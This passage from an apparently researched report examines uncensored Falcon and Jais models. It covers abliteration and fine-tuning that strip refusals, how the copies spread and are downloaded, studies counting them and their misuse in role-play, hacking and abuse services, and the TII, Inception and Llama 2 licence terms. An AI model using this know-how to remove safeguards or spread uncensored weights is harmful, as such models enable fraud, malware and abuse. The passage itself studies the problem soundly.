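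There is therefore good evidence that Jais needed special handling, but it is only conjecture that this stopped anyone from uncensoring it. There are two good reasons to doubt it. First, mainstream training software now works with Jais, which NVIDIA includes in the documentation for its AutoModel training tool. Second, someone with that tool could train a Jais base model on conversations without refusals, which doesn't require an abliteration tool.

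The adapted models are a bigger problem for this explanation. They come in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes, and the *Jais Family Model Card* explains that they started from Llama 2. Hugging Face tags the adapted 7B model as "llama", with no custom code. Tools written for Llama should work on it with little adjustment, as they probably did on Falcon 3. If unfamiliar architecture were the main obstacle, uncensored versions of the adapted models would be the first to appear. The searches did not look for such versions by name, though, so some may exist.

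The adapted models are the easiest Jais models to alter, but people may ignore them for the simpler reason that they are not very good. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Inception reports that the adapted 7B chat model followed every instruction in only 22.5% of the Arabic prompts. The 6.7B model that Inception trained from scratch got the same score, while Jais 2 8B got 58.2%.

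### Base models and gated downloads

Inception lists ten pairs of base and chat models in the Jais family, ranging from 590 million to 70 billion weights. These base models could make abliteration unnecessary for anyone willing to train their own chat version.

This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of abliterated copies of the older models, but it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have published a Jais trained without refusals. Hartford trained the Falcon base models that way and advertised the results as uncensored. Some people may have done the same with Jais for private use. The 13B base model still had 852 downloads in a month in May 2026, but there is no way to tell from the count how people used it.

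The explanation does not apply to Jais 2, because Inception's collection contained only two chat models and no base models in March 2026. Anyone who wanted a Jais 2 without refusals would have to remove them from a chat model.

In March 2026, that person would also have had to log in to Hugging Face, accept conditions and share their contact information before downloading Jais 2 70B. A mirror of the quantised 8B model's page shows the same requirement that month. Inception had restricted downloads before. The *Jais* entry in the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, recorded in April 2025 that the adapted 70B chat model was behind a consent form.

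Inception had probably removed the gate for the smaller model, Jais 2 8B, by August 2026. Copies of the pages for that model and its quantised version from that month show no gate notice. A copy of the *huihui-ai/Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* page from the same month does show one, so the notices had not disappeared from all saved pages. There is no comparable August copy for the 70B model.

Gating is a weak explanation for the absence of uncensored versions of Jais. A gate can discourage people who want to stay anonymous, but a user who accepts the conditions can edit the weights like those of any other open model. The August copy of the page for the first Jais chat model shows no gate, yet the searches found no uncensored version of that model. They also found no evidence that a gate had deterred anyone from altering Jais.

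### Uncensored models that already write Arabic

Several general-purpose models can write Arabic, and people have already removed refusals from some of them, so someone who wants uncensored Arabic text does not necessarily need Jais.

Featherless, for example, lists an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B (*huihui-ai/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated*, 2024). DreamFast offers an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B with fewer refusals (*Gemma 3 12B IT*). Inception compared the original versions of both models with Jais 2 8B in Arabic tests.

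The table gives two of Inception's measures. The IFEval column shows the percentage of Arabic prompts for which the model followed every instruction. The AraGen column shows an overall score out of 100 for the model's written Arabic answers, based on qualities such as correctness, completeness and helpfulness.

| Original model | IFEval, Arabic | AraGen | Uncensored version found |
|---|---|---|---|
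| Jais 2 8B | 58.17 | 58.64 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.66 | 36.52 | Of a larger Qwen3 model |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.04 | 47.46 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not comparable | 52.42 | Yes |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 31.93 | 47.28 | No |

Gemma's AraGen score comes from the card for the quantised Jais 2. That card labels its columns differently, but its first column matches the main card's overall scores for the other models. The quantised model's card also gives much lower Arabic IFEval scores than the main card for every model that both cover, including 37.92 for Jais 2 8B, so its Arabic IFEval figure for Gemma doesn't belong in the same column as the main card's scores.

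Jais 2 roughly matches or beats Qwen models of similar size in these results, so the availability of stronger Arabic models doesn't explain why people ignore Jais. Qwen3 8B follows Arabic instructions about as well as Jais 2 8B, but its written answers are much worse. The pattern is similar among the large models. Jais 2 70B scores 70.71 on AraGen, against 62.58 for Qwen2.5 72B, while the two are almost equal on Arabic IFEval. Inception ran these comparisons on its own model, and they leave out newer Qwen models that may write better Arabic.

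The other models could still be good enough for many purposes. They are also more attractive to anyone who works mainly in English, where Qwen3 8B followed every instruction in 74.9% of prompts and Jais 2 8B in 63.1%. An uploader who wants a large audience would therefore have good reason to choose Qwen first.

It is unknown whether the uncensored versions meet a demand for Arabic. No source found for this report documents people using them in Arabic or tests how often they refuse Arabic requests. The edit to Falcon 3 3B reduced refusals in all four languages its maker tested, so an edited Qwen may well refuse less in Arabic too. But DreamFast recommends the altered Gemma for processing text prompts in video-generation software, which has little to do with Arabic conversation. Perhaps Arabic speakers who want an uncensored model already use Qwen, or perhaps few Arabic speakers want one.

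## How did the uncensored versions spread, and what were they used for?

The abliterated Falcon 3 10B is the easiest Falcon derivative to follow, because its page lists what other people made from it. In April 2025, about four months after its release, huihui-ai's page on Hugging Face listed 18 quantised copies, three merges, two adapters and one further fine-tune. (A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a new one.)

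The quantised copies are much smaller than the original, which takes up about 21 GB at 16 bits per weight. Around January 2025, Triangle104 published *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated-Q6_K-GGUF*, which takes up 8.46 GB. Triangle104's *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated-Q4_K_S-GGUF* is compressed further. Making these copies took little skill, because Triangle104 used an automatic conversion service on Hugging Face. Another uploader, itlwas, used the same service to make *Falcon3-3B-Instruct-abliterated-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, a copy of the 3B version.

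Compressing the uncensored models does not restore refusals. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of compressed models and to the uncensored models they were made from. The compressed models answered 68.1% of the prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 71.9% for the uncompressed ones.

darkc0de fine-tuned huihui-ai's already uncensored 10B model in two more rounds, the second meant to "further uncensor the model", and published the result under a different licence label. Seven other uncensored versions started from TII's own weights. According to darkc0de, the model shows no refusals "when prompted correctly", which leaves open how often it refuses otherwise.

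Merging an uncensored model with another model can partly restore its refusals. Lin and colleagues tested a merge of two other models that had answered 85% and 47% of the harmful prompts, and the merged model answered 58%. *FalconSlerp 3B* combines huihui-ai's 3B version with someone else's variant of Falcon 3 3B. It may likewise refuse more often than huihui-ai's version, but its page gives no refusal results.

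huihui-ai also put the Falcon 3 models in the Ollama library, a separate site with its own storage. huihui-ai's page there offers 21 versions in four sizes.

### Would deleting the first upload remove the model?

Deleting huihui-ai's original page on Hugging Face would leave nearly all of these models in place. The quantised copies, the Ollama versions, the merges and darkc0de's fine-tune are all complete models that do not need to fetch anything from that page.

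The full-precision weights of the smallest model, the 1B, would still be available if the original upload disappeared. bartowski's set of 1B copies includes a 16-bit file of 3.34 GB, and Ollama has one of about the same size. Anyone could use either file to keep altering the model. mradermacher has also published compressed copies of the 1B model. These are less useful for further training because compression discards detail, but they work well for chatting.

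10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of who makes and copies these models, says that Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after March 2026. It does not say whether the site or the user deleted them. At least two of the 18 quantised copies of the Falcon 10B model presumably disappeared with the account, but copies on other accounts would have been unaffected.

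The model is somewhat less safe from deletion than the figure of 18 suggests, since one person may have made many of the copies. Across the field, 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies it counted, and mradermacher alone had made 36%. Losing those accounts would remove far more copies than losing any one maker. 10a Labs infers from the number and location of the copies that models survive deletion, but it did not follow a deleted model to see how easily people could still find it.

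Copies of Hartford's Falcon models are older. By July 2023, TheBloke was already replacing one set of compressed 40B files with another in a newer format, according to *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40B-GGML*. TheBloke's *Eric Hartford's WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40B GPTQ* is a separate compressed copy that includes Hartford's full model card, so both the model and his description would remain available if his page disappeared. *ehartford-WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b-gguf*, by maddes8cht, offers 14 more files, ranging from 17.4 to 44.5 GB. A copy of the 7B model uploaded in July 2023 was still on ethan1278's profile in April 2025.

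Old formats probably limit use of the 2023 models more than any deletion has, because files that survive may still become hard to run. TheBloke's GPTQ copy, for example, needed particular versions of several programs and came with a warning that it would be very slow.

### How many people downloaded them?

The download counts are low. Those for Hartford's 40B model come from two saved copies of its page, *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b* and a later one under a new account name, QuixiAI's *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b*. The count for TheBloke's compressed version comes from *Eric Hartford's WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40B GGML*. The Falcon 3 figures come from the pages already mentioned, from huihui-ai's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct-abliterated*, and from two more Ollama pages, huihui_ai's *falcon3-abliterated:1b-instruct-q8_0* and *falcon3-abliterated:1b-instruct-fp16*.

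| Model | Hub | Downloads | Date of saved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford's Falcon 40B | Hugging Face | 101 in a month | November 2025 |
| The same, under the QuixiAI account | Hugging Face | 8 in a month | March 2026 |
| TheBloke's GGML copy of the 40B | Hugging Face | 3 in a month | December 2024 |
| Abliterated Falcon 3 1B | Hugging Face | 76 in a month | March 2025 |
| Abliterated Falcon 3 10B | Hugging Face | 71 in a month | April 2025 |
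| FalconSlerp 3B | Hugging Face | 12 in a month | March 2025 |
| Abliterated Falcon 3, all sizes | Ollama | 1,618 in total | April 2026 |
| Abliterated Falcon 3, all sizes | Ollama | 1,711 or 1,816 in total | June 2026 |

The figure of 101 may be older than it looks, because a search index lists the same number for March 2025. The fall to 8 therefore took between four months and a year. The two Ollama totals for June come from different pages saved on the same day, and one was probably out of date.

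Hugging Face shows downloads over the last month, while Ollama shows a running total. From mid-April to mid-June 2026, the Ollama total rose by between 93 and 198, or roughly two or three downloads a day across all four sizes. That is very little, but people were still downloading the models about a year and a half after huihui-ai made them.

Each download count also covers only its own page. The 71 downloads of the 10B model exclude the copies that Triangle104 and others published. Most of those copies have no recorded figure, so nobody can calculate a reliable total for the whole chain. Download counts don't measure use either, because someone may download a model and never run it, while an operator can download it once and offer it to thousands of people.

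The counts are more useful for comparing models from the same maker on the same site. In June 2026, huihui_ai's *qwen3-abliterated* had 188,600 downloads on Ollama, about a hundred times as many as the Falcon version. An altered version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 672,800, according to huihui_ai's profile. Since the maker, site and general method were the same, the difference probably reflects demand for the original models. The Qwen3 version also comes in more sizes, which may have helped it a little.

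The gap is smaller among Hartford's models. QuixiAI's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, from the same series but not based on Falcon, had 170 monthly downloads in August 2026. It also had 44 Spaces (small web applications hosted on Hugging Face), compared with three for the Falcon 40B version.

### Two counts of the whole field

Two studies have tried to count uncensored models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues report 11,598, and 10a Labs reports 3,471 "original" ones. The counts are closer than they look, but the two teams found their models in very different ways.

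Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 candidates by July 2025, mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 training datasets. They then linked each model to the models and datasets it came from, rather like a family tree. A neural network turned each card into a list of numbers and adjusted that list according to the model's relatives:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list of numbers for a relative u of model v, αᵥᵤ is that relative's weight, and W is a set of learned values. The sum runs over all of v's relatives, and the network uses the result to classify v as uncensored or not. It can therefore classify a model with an almost empty card if, for example, its maker trained it from an unmoderated model on harmful examples.

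The team trained the network on 1,218 models labelled uncensored and 1,218 with stated safety training. On labelled models held back from training, its precision (the share of models it classed as uncensored that were) was 98.85%, compared with 82.60% for simple keyword matching. These were fairly easy cases, because most of the uncensored models were openly described as such and the others came from established organisations. A hobbyist's model with a vague model card is harder to judge, so precision across the whole collection may be lower.

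10a Labs began by searching for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and collecting everything published by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into originals, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false alarms. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates. No person checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

Most of the difference between the totals comes from compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues include and 10a Labs counts separately.

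| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018 (3,471 originals, 547 merges) |
| All models | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Base models that nobody altered | Included | Excluded |

With everything included, the totals are within about 5% of each other, partly by coincidence, since the periods overlap for only a year and a half and the definitions differ. How base models are treated matters most for popularity. Lin and colleagues point out that some of their models have had millions of downloads, but none of the ten most downloaded has "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name, and five of those ten are ordinary base models, such as Mistral 7B.

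Both studies found rapid growth. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when the Heretic tool made abliteration much easier. The Heretic version of Falcon 3 3B seems to date from this later period.

Lin and colleagues found that only 1,916 of these models, or 16.52%, had a Hugging Face label marking them as not for all audiences.

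### Falcon and Jais in the two studies

Neither study mentions Falcon or Jais by name in its text. The closest reference is 10a Labs' breakdown by country, which attributes 57% of the models to Western developers, 38% to Chinese developers and 1% to developers elsewhere, with the UAE and South Korea as examples. If that 1% refers to all 12,360 repositories in the study, including datasets, it amounts to about 120, and the UAE accounts for only some of them.

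This estimate could easily miss some Falcon models. 10a Labs started its count in January 2024, after Hartford had published his Falcon models. It could not identify the origin of another 4%, often because whoever repackaged the model had not named the original.

Lin and colleagues sorted models by technical design, so they would probably have counted Falcon 3 models as Llama, as Sokhansanj's survey may have done. Of the 5,294 models that published the relevant file, 4,531 used Llama, Mistral or Qwen2 designs. The other 763 were spread across 64 designs and would include any models based on the first Falcon generation.

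The number of uncensored Jais derivatives is even less certain. The two studies report none, and web searches found none, but neither study published a count for Jais that would rule them out.

### What people did with them

Neither study documents any misuse of a Falcon or Jais derivative, and there are a few signs of ordinary use. On the page for maddes8cht's copy of Hartford's 40B model, a user called Nafnlaus started a thread around September 2023 about their experience with it, and another to say thanks. The three Spaces built on the 40B model suggest that a few people also put it into web applications, but the model's page does not describe what the applications do.

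The lack of documented misuse is only weak evidence that none occurred. Lin and colleagues could identify the models behind only 65 of the 188 web services they examined, and some services disguise which model they use. Someone who runs a model at home to write scam messages would not appear in either study.

Both studies document misuse of other models. Among the 52 web services that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories, with some offering more than one. MythoMax, the most commonly used uncensored model, powered 18 of the 52. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse, which it had begun to remove. Its operators had renamed two of Hartford's Dolphin models, using compressed copies from a third-party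 uploader. Falcon derivatives also circulate as compressed copies from third-party uploaders.

Estimates of how often people build harmful software on these models vary widely. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Two security specialists reviewed the code for that study, which concluded that most of the applications had benign purposes. 10a Labs looked at a later period and used a broad definition that covers hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It does not report that any person checked its labels. The 25% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of what the developers advertised, not a measure of actual harm. Most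 of the projects seem to have small audiences, with an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of the applications in 10a Labs' study. The study attributes this mainly to their availability in Ollama's library, arguing that developers choose models that are easy to install. But easy installation does not seem to be enough, because abliterated versions of Falcon 3 have been in the same library since about the end of 2024 and few people have downloaded them.

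However, a model with few users or limited ability can still be misused. Lin and colleagues found sellers on underground forums who claimed to run WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, on GPT-J. GPT-J is a base model with 6 billion weights, fewer than Falcon 7B, and nobody had to uncensor it first.

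## What did the Falcon and Jais licences allow and forbid?

The licences that TII and Inception chose for Falcon and Jais all let people alter the weights and publish the result, and none forbids removing a model's refusals. Since September 2023, TII's licences for new models have bound users to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Inception releases Jais under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not limit what people use the work for.

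TII has changed its terms several times:

| Date | Models | Payment or permission | Acceptable use policy | TII's attribution sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 7B and 40B | Permission for commercial use, and normally 10% of revenue above $1 million | No | Required |
| 31 May 2023 (Apache 2.0) | Falcon 7B and 40B | None | No | Not required |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Permission to host the model for others through an API | Yes | Required |
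| May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B | None | Yes | Required |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B | None | Yes | Required |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 and later models | None | Yes | Required, with new wording |

The last four licences appear together on a page of the Falcon website, where TII (2024) also publishes the terms of its mobile app.

### From royalties to Apache 2.0

TII (2023) first released Falcon 7B and 40B under the TII Falcon LLM License, which it adapted from Apache 2.0. Everyone got a permanent, irrevocable right to alter the models and share the results. But anyone who expected revenue from Falcon had to apply to TII for permission, and to pay TII a share once that revenue passed $1 million a year. If R is a company's yearly revenue from Falcon, and TII had not set a different rate, a company above the threshold owed

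royalty = 0.10 × (R − $1,000,000)

A company that earned $3 million would have paid $200,000.

This licence had no acceptable use policy. TII still had some control, because it could have refused permission to a company that wanted to sell access to an uncensored Falcon. Hobbyists did not need permission, but they had to share their versions under the same unmodified licence. They also had to provide the "source" of their changes, which TII defined broadly enough to include training data, so someone who published an uncensored Falcon would also have had to publish the filtered conversations used to train it.

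TII gave up these terms within the month. On 31 May, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced that the model was free for commercial and research use under Apache 2.0. The same day, julien-c, who works for Hugging Face, changed the licence label on Falcon 40B's Hugging Face page to match, as recorded in *license* (2023). julien-c also made this change for Falcon 7B. TII deleted the old licence file from the chat version of the 40B model, according to its *Commit History*. In June 2026, TII still offered the 7B model "without any royalties or restrictions" on its *Falcon-7B* page.

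Apache 2.0 requires people who pass the model on to include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. These conditions don't limit what people use the model for or require it to refuse any requests.

TII also can't revoke a licence it has already granted, though it may choose any terms for a new model, as a participant in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* pointed out. Hartford's uncensored versions of Falcon 7B and 40B can therefore keep circulating under Apache 2.0.

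Hartford uploaded another Falcon model, Cognitive Computations' *samantha-falcon-7b* (2023), on 30 May, a day before TII dropped the royalty. He wrote in its card that users would owe royalties if they profited from the model. This was too strong even then, because the royalty normally started at $1 million of revenue. The warning stayed up after the change. In *Please change*, maddes8cht asked Hartford to correct it and mentioned having already changed the licence on a compressed copy.

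Since TII no longer wanted royalties, that change probably harmed nobody. But strictly speaking, maddes8cht could rely on TII's new terms only for TII's own weights. Hartford had released his changes to those weights under the old licence, and only he could release them under another.

### Falcon 180B and the hosting rule

TII again limited business use with Falcon 180B, though in a different way. Commercial use was free, but TII required permission from anyone who wanted to offer the model, or a fine-tuned version of it, through an inference or fine-tuning API. With an inference API, a company runs a model on its own machines and customers' software sends it prompts.

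The rule would apply to a cloud company that hosted jondurbin's fine-tune of Falcon 180B, the borderline case among the uncensored versions. A chatbot website built on the same model would be exempt, because TII excluded applications and finished products that use the model in the background. The role-play and hacking sites that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models also look exempt.

The hosting rule was therefore a poor way to prevent misuse, and TII probably didn't intend it as one. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece by Alek Tarkowski, treats it as an anti-competitive clause aimed at cloud companies. Tarkowski points out that TII trained the model on Amazon's cloud and Amazon then offered it to customers, and suggests that the rule protected this relationship. This is a guess, as he acknowledges that there was no public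 information about the partnership. The people most likely to make an uncensored version are researchers and amateurs who run the model themselves, and he expected the rule to have little effect on them.

The licence also contains a drafting mistake. People who share Falcon 180B must pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 is about trademarks and the hosting rule is in section 9. A court would probably work out what TII meant.

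### The licence for Falcon 3 and later models

TII dropped the hosting rule with Falcon 2 in May 2024. That December, it rewrote the licence so that it could attach the same text to any new model. The December version was still the newest licence for weights on TII's terms page in March 2026.

The licence goes by more than one name. It is the TII Falcon License in its own text, but the "TII Falcon-LLM License 2.0" on the card for TII's *Falcon3-10B-Base* (2024). Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R have a "Falcon LLM License", a name close to that of the old royalty licence. This is most likely the December 2024 text, since the OSAI Index links to a Falcon 3 page as its source for the Falcon-H1 licence.

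The licence gives everyone a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, irrevocable" right to copy the model, make derivative works from it and distribute them. In return, anyone who shares the model or an altered version must:

- include the restrictions in TII's acceptable use policy, as enforceable terms, in any licence or other agreement that covers the model
- give recipients a copy of TII's licence
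- put prominent notices on the files they changed
- keep certain copyright and attribution notices

Anyone who makes a public statement about a derivative work must say in it that the work "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". The earlier licences used "Falcon LLM technology" instead of "artificial intelligence technology". The work's maker can ask TII for different wording, and TII has agreed not to refuse unreasonably.

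The sentence would put TII's name on every uncensored Falcon 3, which TII presumably did not intend. It works as intended on commercial pages such as NVIDIA's *falcon3-7b-instruct* page, which includes it in the small print about terms.

The attribution duty may have a gap, because it applies only to derivative works. TII defines a derivative work as one whose changes amount, as a whole, to "an original work of authorship". Someone who fine-tunes a model on conversations they selected can fairly claim to have made one. Abliteration is closer to running a program on a file, and making a quantised copy is closer still, so people who do either could argue that they only produced modified copies. They would still have to pass on the policy and the licence and mark their changes, because those duties also cover modified copies.

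Makers can also choose their own licence for a derivative if they otherwise meet TII's conditions. For example, a maker could release an altered Falcon 3 under Apache 2.0, as long as the release included TII's policy as a binding term.

### What the acceptable use policy forbids

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 is very short. Users agree not to use the model or any derivative:

1. in a way that breaks any applicable law
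2. to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to attempt to
3. to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
4. to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B has the same four items, and they were unchanged in July 2026.

All four concern what someone does with the model, and none mentions refusals, safety training or how the weights may be altered. Using TII's original Falcon 3 to write threats to a neighbour therefore breaks the policy, while removing the model's refusals and using it to write crime fiction does not.

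The licence itself comes closest to limiting the making of uncensored versions when it bars users from using the model, or its output, to create other works "for any purpose which conflicts with the Acceptable Use Policy". A person who altered Falcon 3 specifically to harass people would therefore break the licence before sending any messages. But the clause covers only forbidden purposes. huihui-ai's model cards describe a proof of concept for removing refusals, and TII's list of forbidden uses doesn't include demonstrating a technique.

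The first item covers most of what the policy forbids, since fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse material are illegal almost everywhere. It also makes the policy vary from place to place. Sexual role-play between adults, which TII does not forbid separately, may be legal where one user lives and illegal where another does.

TII's policy does not match its models' refusals. In places the policy is stricter than the refusal training of any ordinary chat model. "Disparage" could cover a harsh restaurant review, and a ban on harming living beings "in any way", read literally, would include advice on getting rid of rats. The third item requires an intention to harm, so a user who spreads false health advice believing it is true has not broken it.

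### Could TII add a ban on removing refusals?

TII could probably add such a ban to the policy. The TII licence refers to the latest version of the policy and allows TII to update it "from time to time". Users are expected to check the website for changes, and TII doesn't promise to notify them. The licence sets no limit on what a new version may contain. In the discussion of Falcon 180B's licence, one participant complained that TII could put a company out of business by adding one line.

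However, a ban would conflict with the irrevocable right to make derivative works. TII could reply that it granted that right "subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence, which include following the current policy, so anyone who downloaded Falcon 3 accepted that the rules might change. A maker could answer that a right is not irrevocable if TII can withdraw it by editing a web page. TII's argument seems stronger for alterations made after the ban, and the maker's for a model that was lawful when published. No court appears to have decided the question for a licence like this one.

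Even if the ban were valid, it would apply to only some of the uncensored versions. Hartford's two models come from weights under Apache 2.0, which has no policy for TII to update. The other five come from Falcon 3, and their makers altered the weights before any ban, so a rule against removing refusals would have little effect on them unless TII also banned using or sharing the results. TII publishes separate policies for Falcon 180B and Falcon 3, so it would also have to change more than one document to cover its whole range.

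TII already has a similar rule for its mobile app. The app's terms, in force since 3 November 2025, forbid users to "attempt to bypass safety systems or access controls". The rule presumably targets people who try to trick the model with prompts. TII can enforce it by suspending their accounts, but that wouldn't stop someone running their own copy of the weights.

The app's users also accept any other terms that TII publishes for Falcon, including the licences for the weights. But someone who downloads Falcon 3 and never installs the app has not agreed to the app's rules. TII chose the law and courts of the UAE for the app's terms, but specified no country's law in its licence for the weights.

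### Is Falcon open source?

According to Open Future, TII has described all its models as "open source or open access". This is accurate for Falcon 7B and 40B, because their Apache 2.0 licence meets the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software licences. The definition requires a licence to allow modified versions and not to exclude particular fields of use. TII's later licences fail the requirement on fields of use because of their acceptable use policy.

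JLouisBiz is right that Falcon 3's licence isn't open source, but *Falcon LLM is proprietary license, while deceptfully advertised as "Open Source"* objects mainly to the 10% royalty and the rule that hobbyists must reuse TII's licence. Both terms come from the May 2023 licence, which TII never applied to Falcon 3. The similar names of the two licences may explain the mistake. The OSAI Index also describes the licence on Falcon-H1 as "not an open license".

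Tarkowski argues that use restrictions and hosting limits should be judged separately. He notes that some advocates of open source reject both, while others see use restrictions as a way to balance sharing against risk. He finds the hosting limits more controversial, and TII has since dropped them. The remaining policy forbids crime, abuse and harassment, and few people would miss the freedom to use the models for those purposes.

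The dispute limits what TII can do about uncensored versions. A licence that forbade removing refusals would fail the Open Source Definition by restricting both use and modification, which would make it even harder for TII to call the model open.

### Jais and Apache 2.0

Inception released the first Jais, the larger Jais family and Jais 2 under Apache 2.0, and Jais 2 8B still had that licence in August 2026. Anyone may remove the models' refusals and publish or sell the result, on the same few conditions that apply to Falcon 7B. The licence does not give them the right to use the Jais name as a brand, but they may say where the model came from.

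The model cards look stricter. In the *Jais Family Model Card*, Inception says that using the models in ways that break the law is "prohibited" and that they "should not" be used for hate speech, misinformation, handling personal information or high-stakes decisions without human oversight. The card for *Jais 2* 70B has a similar list, headed "Inappropriate Use Cases", that also includes extremist content and attempts to infer sensitive information about people. Neither list mentions removing refusals.

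These lists are probably advice rather than conditions of the licence. On the family card, Inception calls the licence "full open-source" and refers readers to Apache 2.0 for the permissions and limitations. Apache 2.0 has no clause that brings in rules from a model card or requires anyone to pass them on. Someone who used an uncensored Jais for fraud would still be breaking the law, but not necessarily Inception's licence. TII, by contrast, makes its policy part of its licence.

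In March 2026, users had to accept conditions to access Jais 2 70B. If those conditions included limits on use, they might form a separate agreement binding the person who accepted them. People who later got a copy from that person would have accepted only Apache 2.0.

Airev's *Jais-Inception-70b*, the closest model to an uncensored Jais found for this report, has its own "airev-model-license" instead of this licence. Its files also include Meta's Llama 3 licence, so anyone who wants to alter the model needs to check at least two sets of terms.

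### The Jais models built on Llama 2

The three sizes of "adapted" Jais have a more serious licensing problem because Inception built them on Llama 2, which Meta released under its own licence rather than Apache 2.0. Open Future describes Meta's licence as a mixture of ordinary open-source terms, restrictions on use and anti-competitive clauses.

Under Meta's terms, anyone who passes on Llama 2 or a derivative must give the recipient a copy of Meta's licence. Copies of Meta's material must include a notice that names the licence and Meta's copyright. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which is far longer than TII's and names weapons, malware and fraud. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 2 need separate permission.

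The *Jais Family Model Card* states that the adapted models are "built on top of Llama-2", but the only licence it names is Apache 2.0 and the only copyright notice is Inception's. It does not mention Meta's licence or policy. An April 2025 entry in the OSAI Index listed the base weights of the adapted 70B model as "based on LLama2" and the finished weights as Apache 2.0, without noting the mismatch.

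Inception changed Llama 2 a great deal. Inception's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models to Champion Arabic* (2024) explains that the team doubled the model's vocabulary so it could process Arabic more efficiently. The team first trained only the numbers that represent the vocabulary, then trained all of the weights, using 371 billion tokens (pieces of text) in total for the 70B model and 39 billion for the 7B. Inception can license its own contribution as it likes, but it can't use Apache 2.0 to release people from Meta's conditions on the part that came from Meta, unless Meta agreed.

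Meta may have agreed to the Apache label in a private deal, as companies often do. A copy of Meta's licence among the downloaded files would meet part of that licence's requirements. Without either the agreement or the copy, the Apache label is wrong or at least incomplete.

Adapted Jais models are the easiest Jais models to alter, and someone who uncensored one and trusted its label would think that no acceptable use policy applied. If they or a user then broke Meta's policy, Meta would have grounds to complain, although its name does not appear in the card's licence section.

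### Did the makers of uncensored versions follow the terms?

Three Falcon derivatives show how the duties worked in practice: Hartford's 7B model of 2023, huihui-ai's abliterated Falcon 3, and darkc0de's further fine-tune of huihui-ai's 10B version.

| | Hartford's Falcon 7B | Abliterated Falcon 3 | darkc0de's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on TII's original | Apache 2.0 | TII Falcon License | TII Falcon License |
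| Label on the altered version | Apache 2.0 | Falcon LLM license | Apache 2.0 |
| Removing refusals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Giving recipients the licence | Unclear, possibly the wrong one | Text on Ollama, link on Hugging Face | TII's licence not on the card |
| Passing on TII's policy | Not required | Done through TII's licence | Missed |
| Stating what changed | Done on the card | Done on the card | Done on the card |
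| TII's attribution sentence | Not required | Missing | Missing |

Hartford benefited from the switch to Apache 2.0, which TII announced one day before Cognitive Computations uploaded his 7B model on 1 June 2023. The model's card names the Falcon base model and describes his filtering, as does the card for *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b*. Apache 2.0 requires notices on the changed files, so the cards alone might not satisfy a strict reading of the licence, but they make clear that these models are not TII's.

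It is less clear which licence Hartford passed on. The 7B model's page had an Apache 2.0 label by 2024, but the licence file Cognitive Computations uploaded with the model is 16.4 kB, about the length of TII's royalty licence and over 40% longer than Apache 2.0. Hartford may have copied the old licence from TII's files before TII removed it. TheBloke labelled a compressed copy of the same model "other" in *Eric Hartford's WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 7B GGML*. These differences have little effect on what users may do, because TII's original is available under Apache 2.0.

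huihui-ai did better than one might expect from someone removing a developer's safety training. The card for the 7B version of huihui-ai's abliterated Falcon 3 names TII's licence and links to TII's terms. On Ollama, huihui-ai includes the text of the December 2024 licence with the model. Because that licence requires users to follow TII's policy, including it is enough to pass the policy on. A link is a weaker substitute for the copy that TII asks for, particularly if TII later changes the page. The cards also state that these are altered versions, and name the originals.

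The attribution sentence is missing from both the 7B and 10B cards. huihui-ai could argue that it isn't required because abliteration is too mechanical to produce a derivative work. If that argument fails, the omission is a small breach, though TII may even prefer it.

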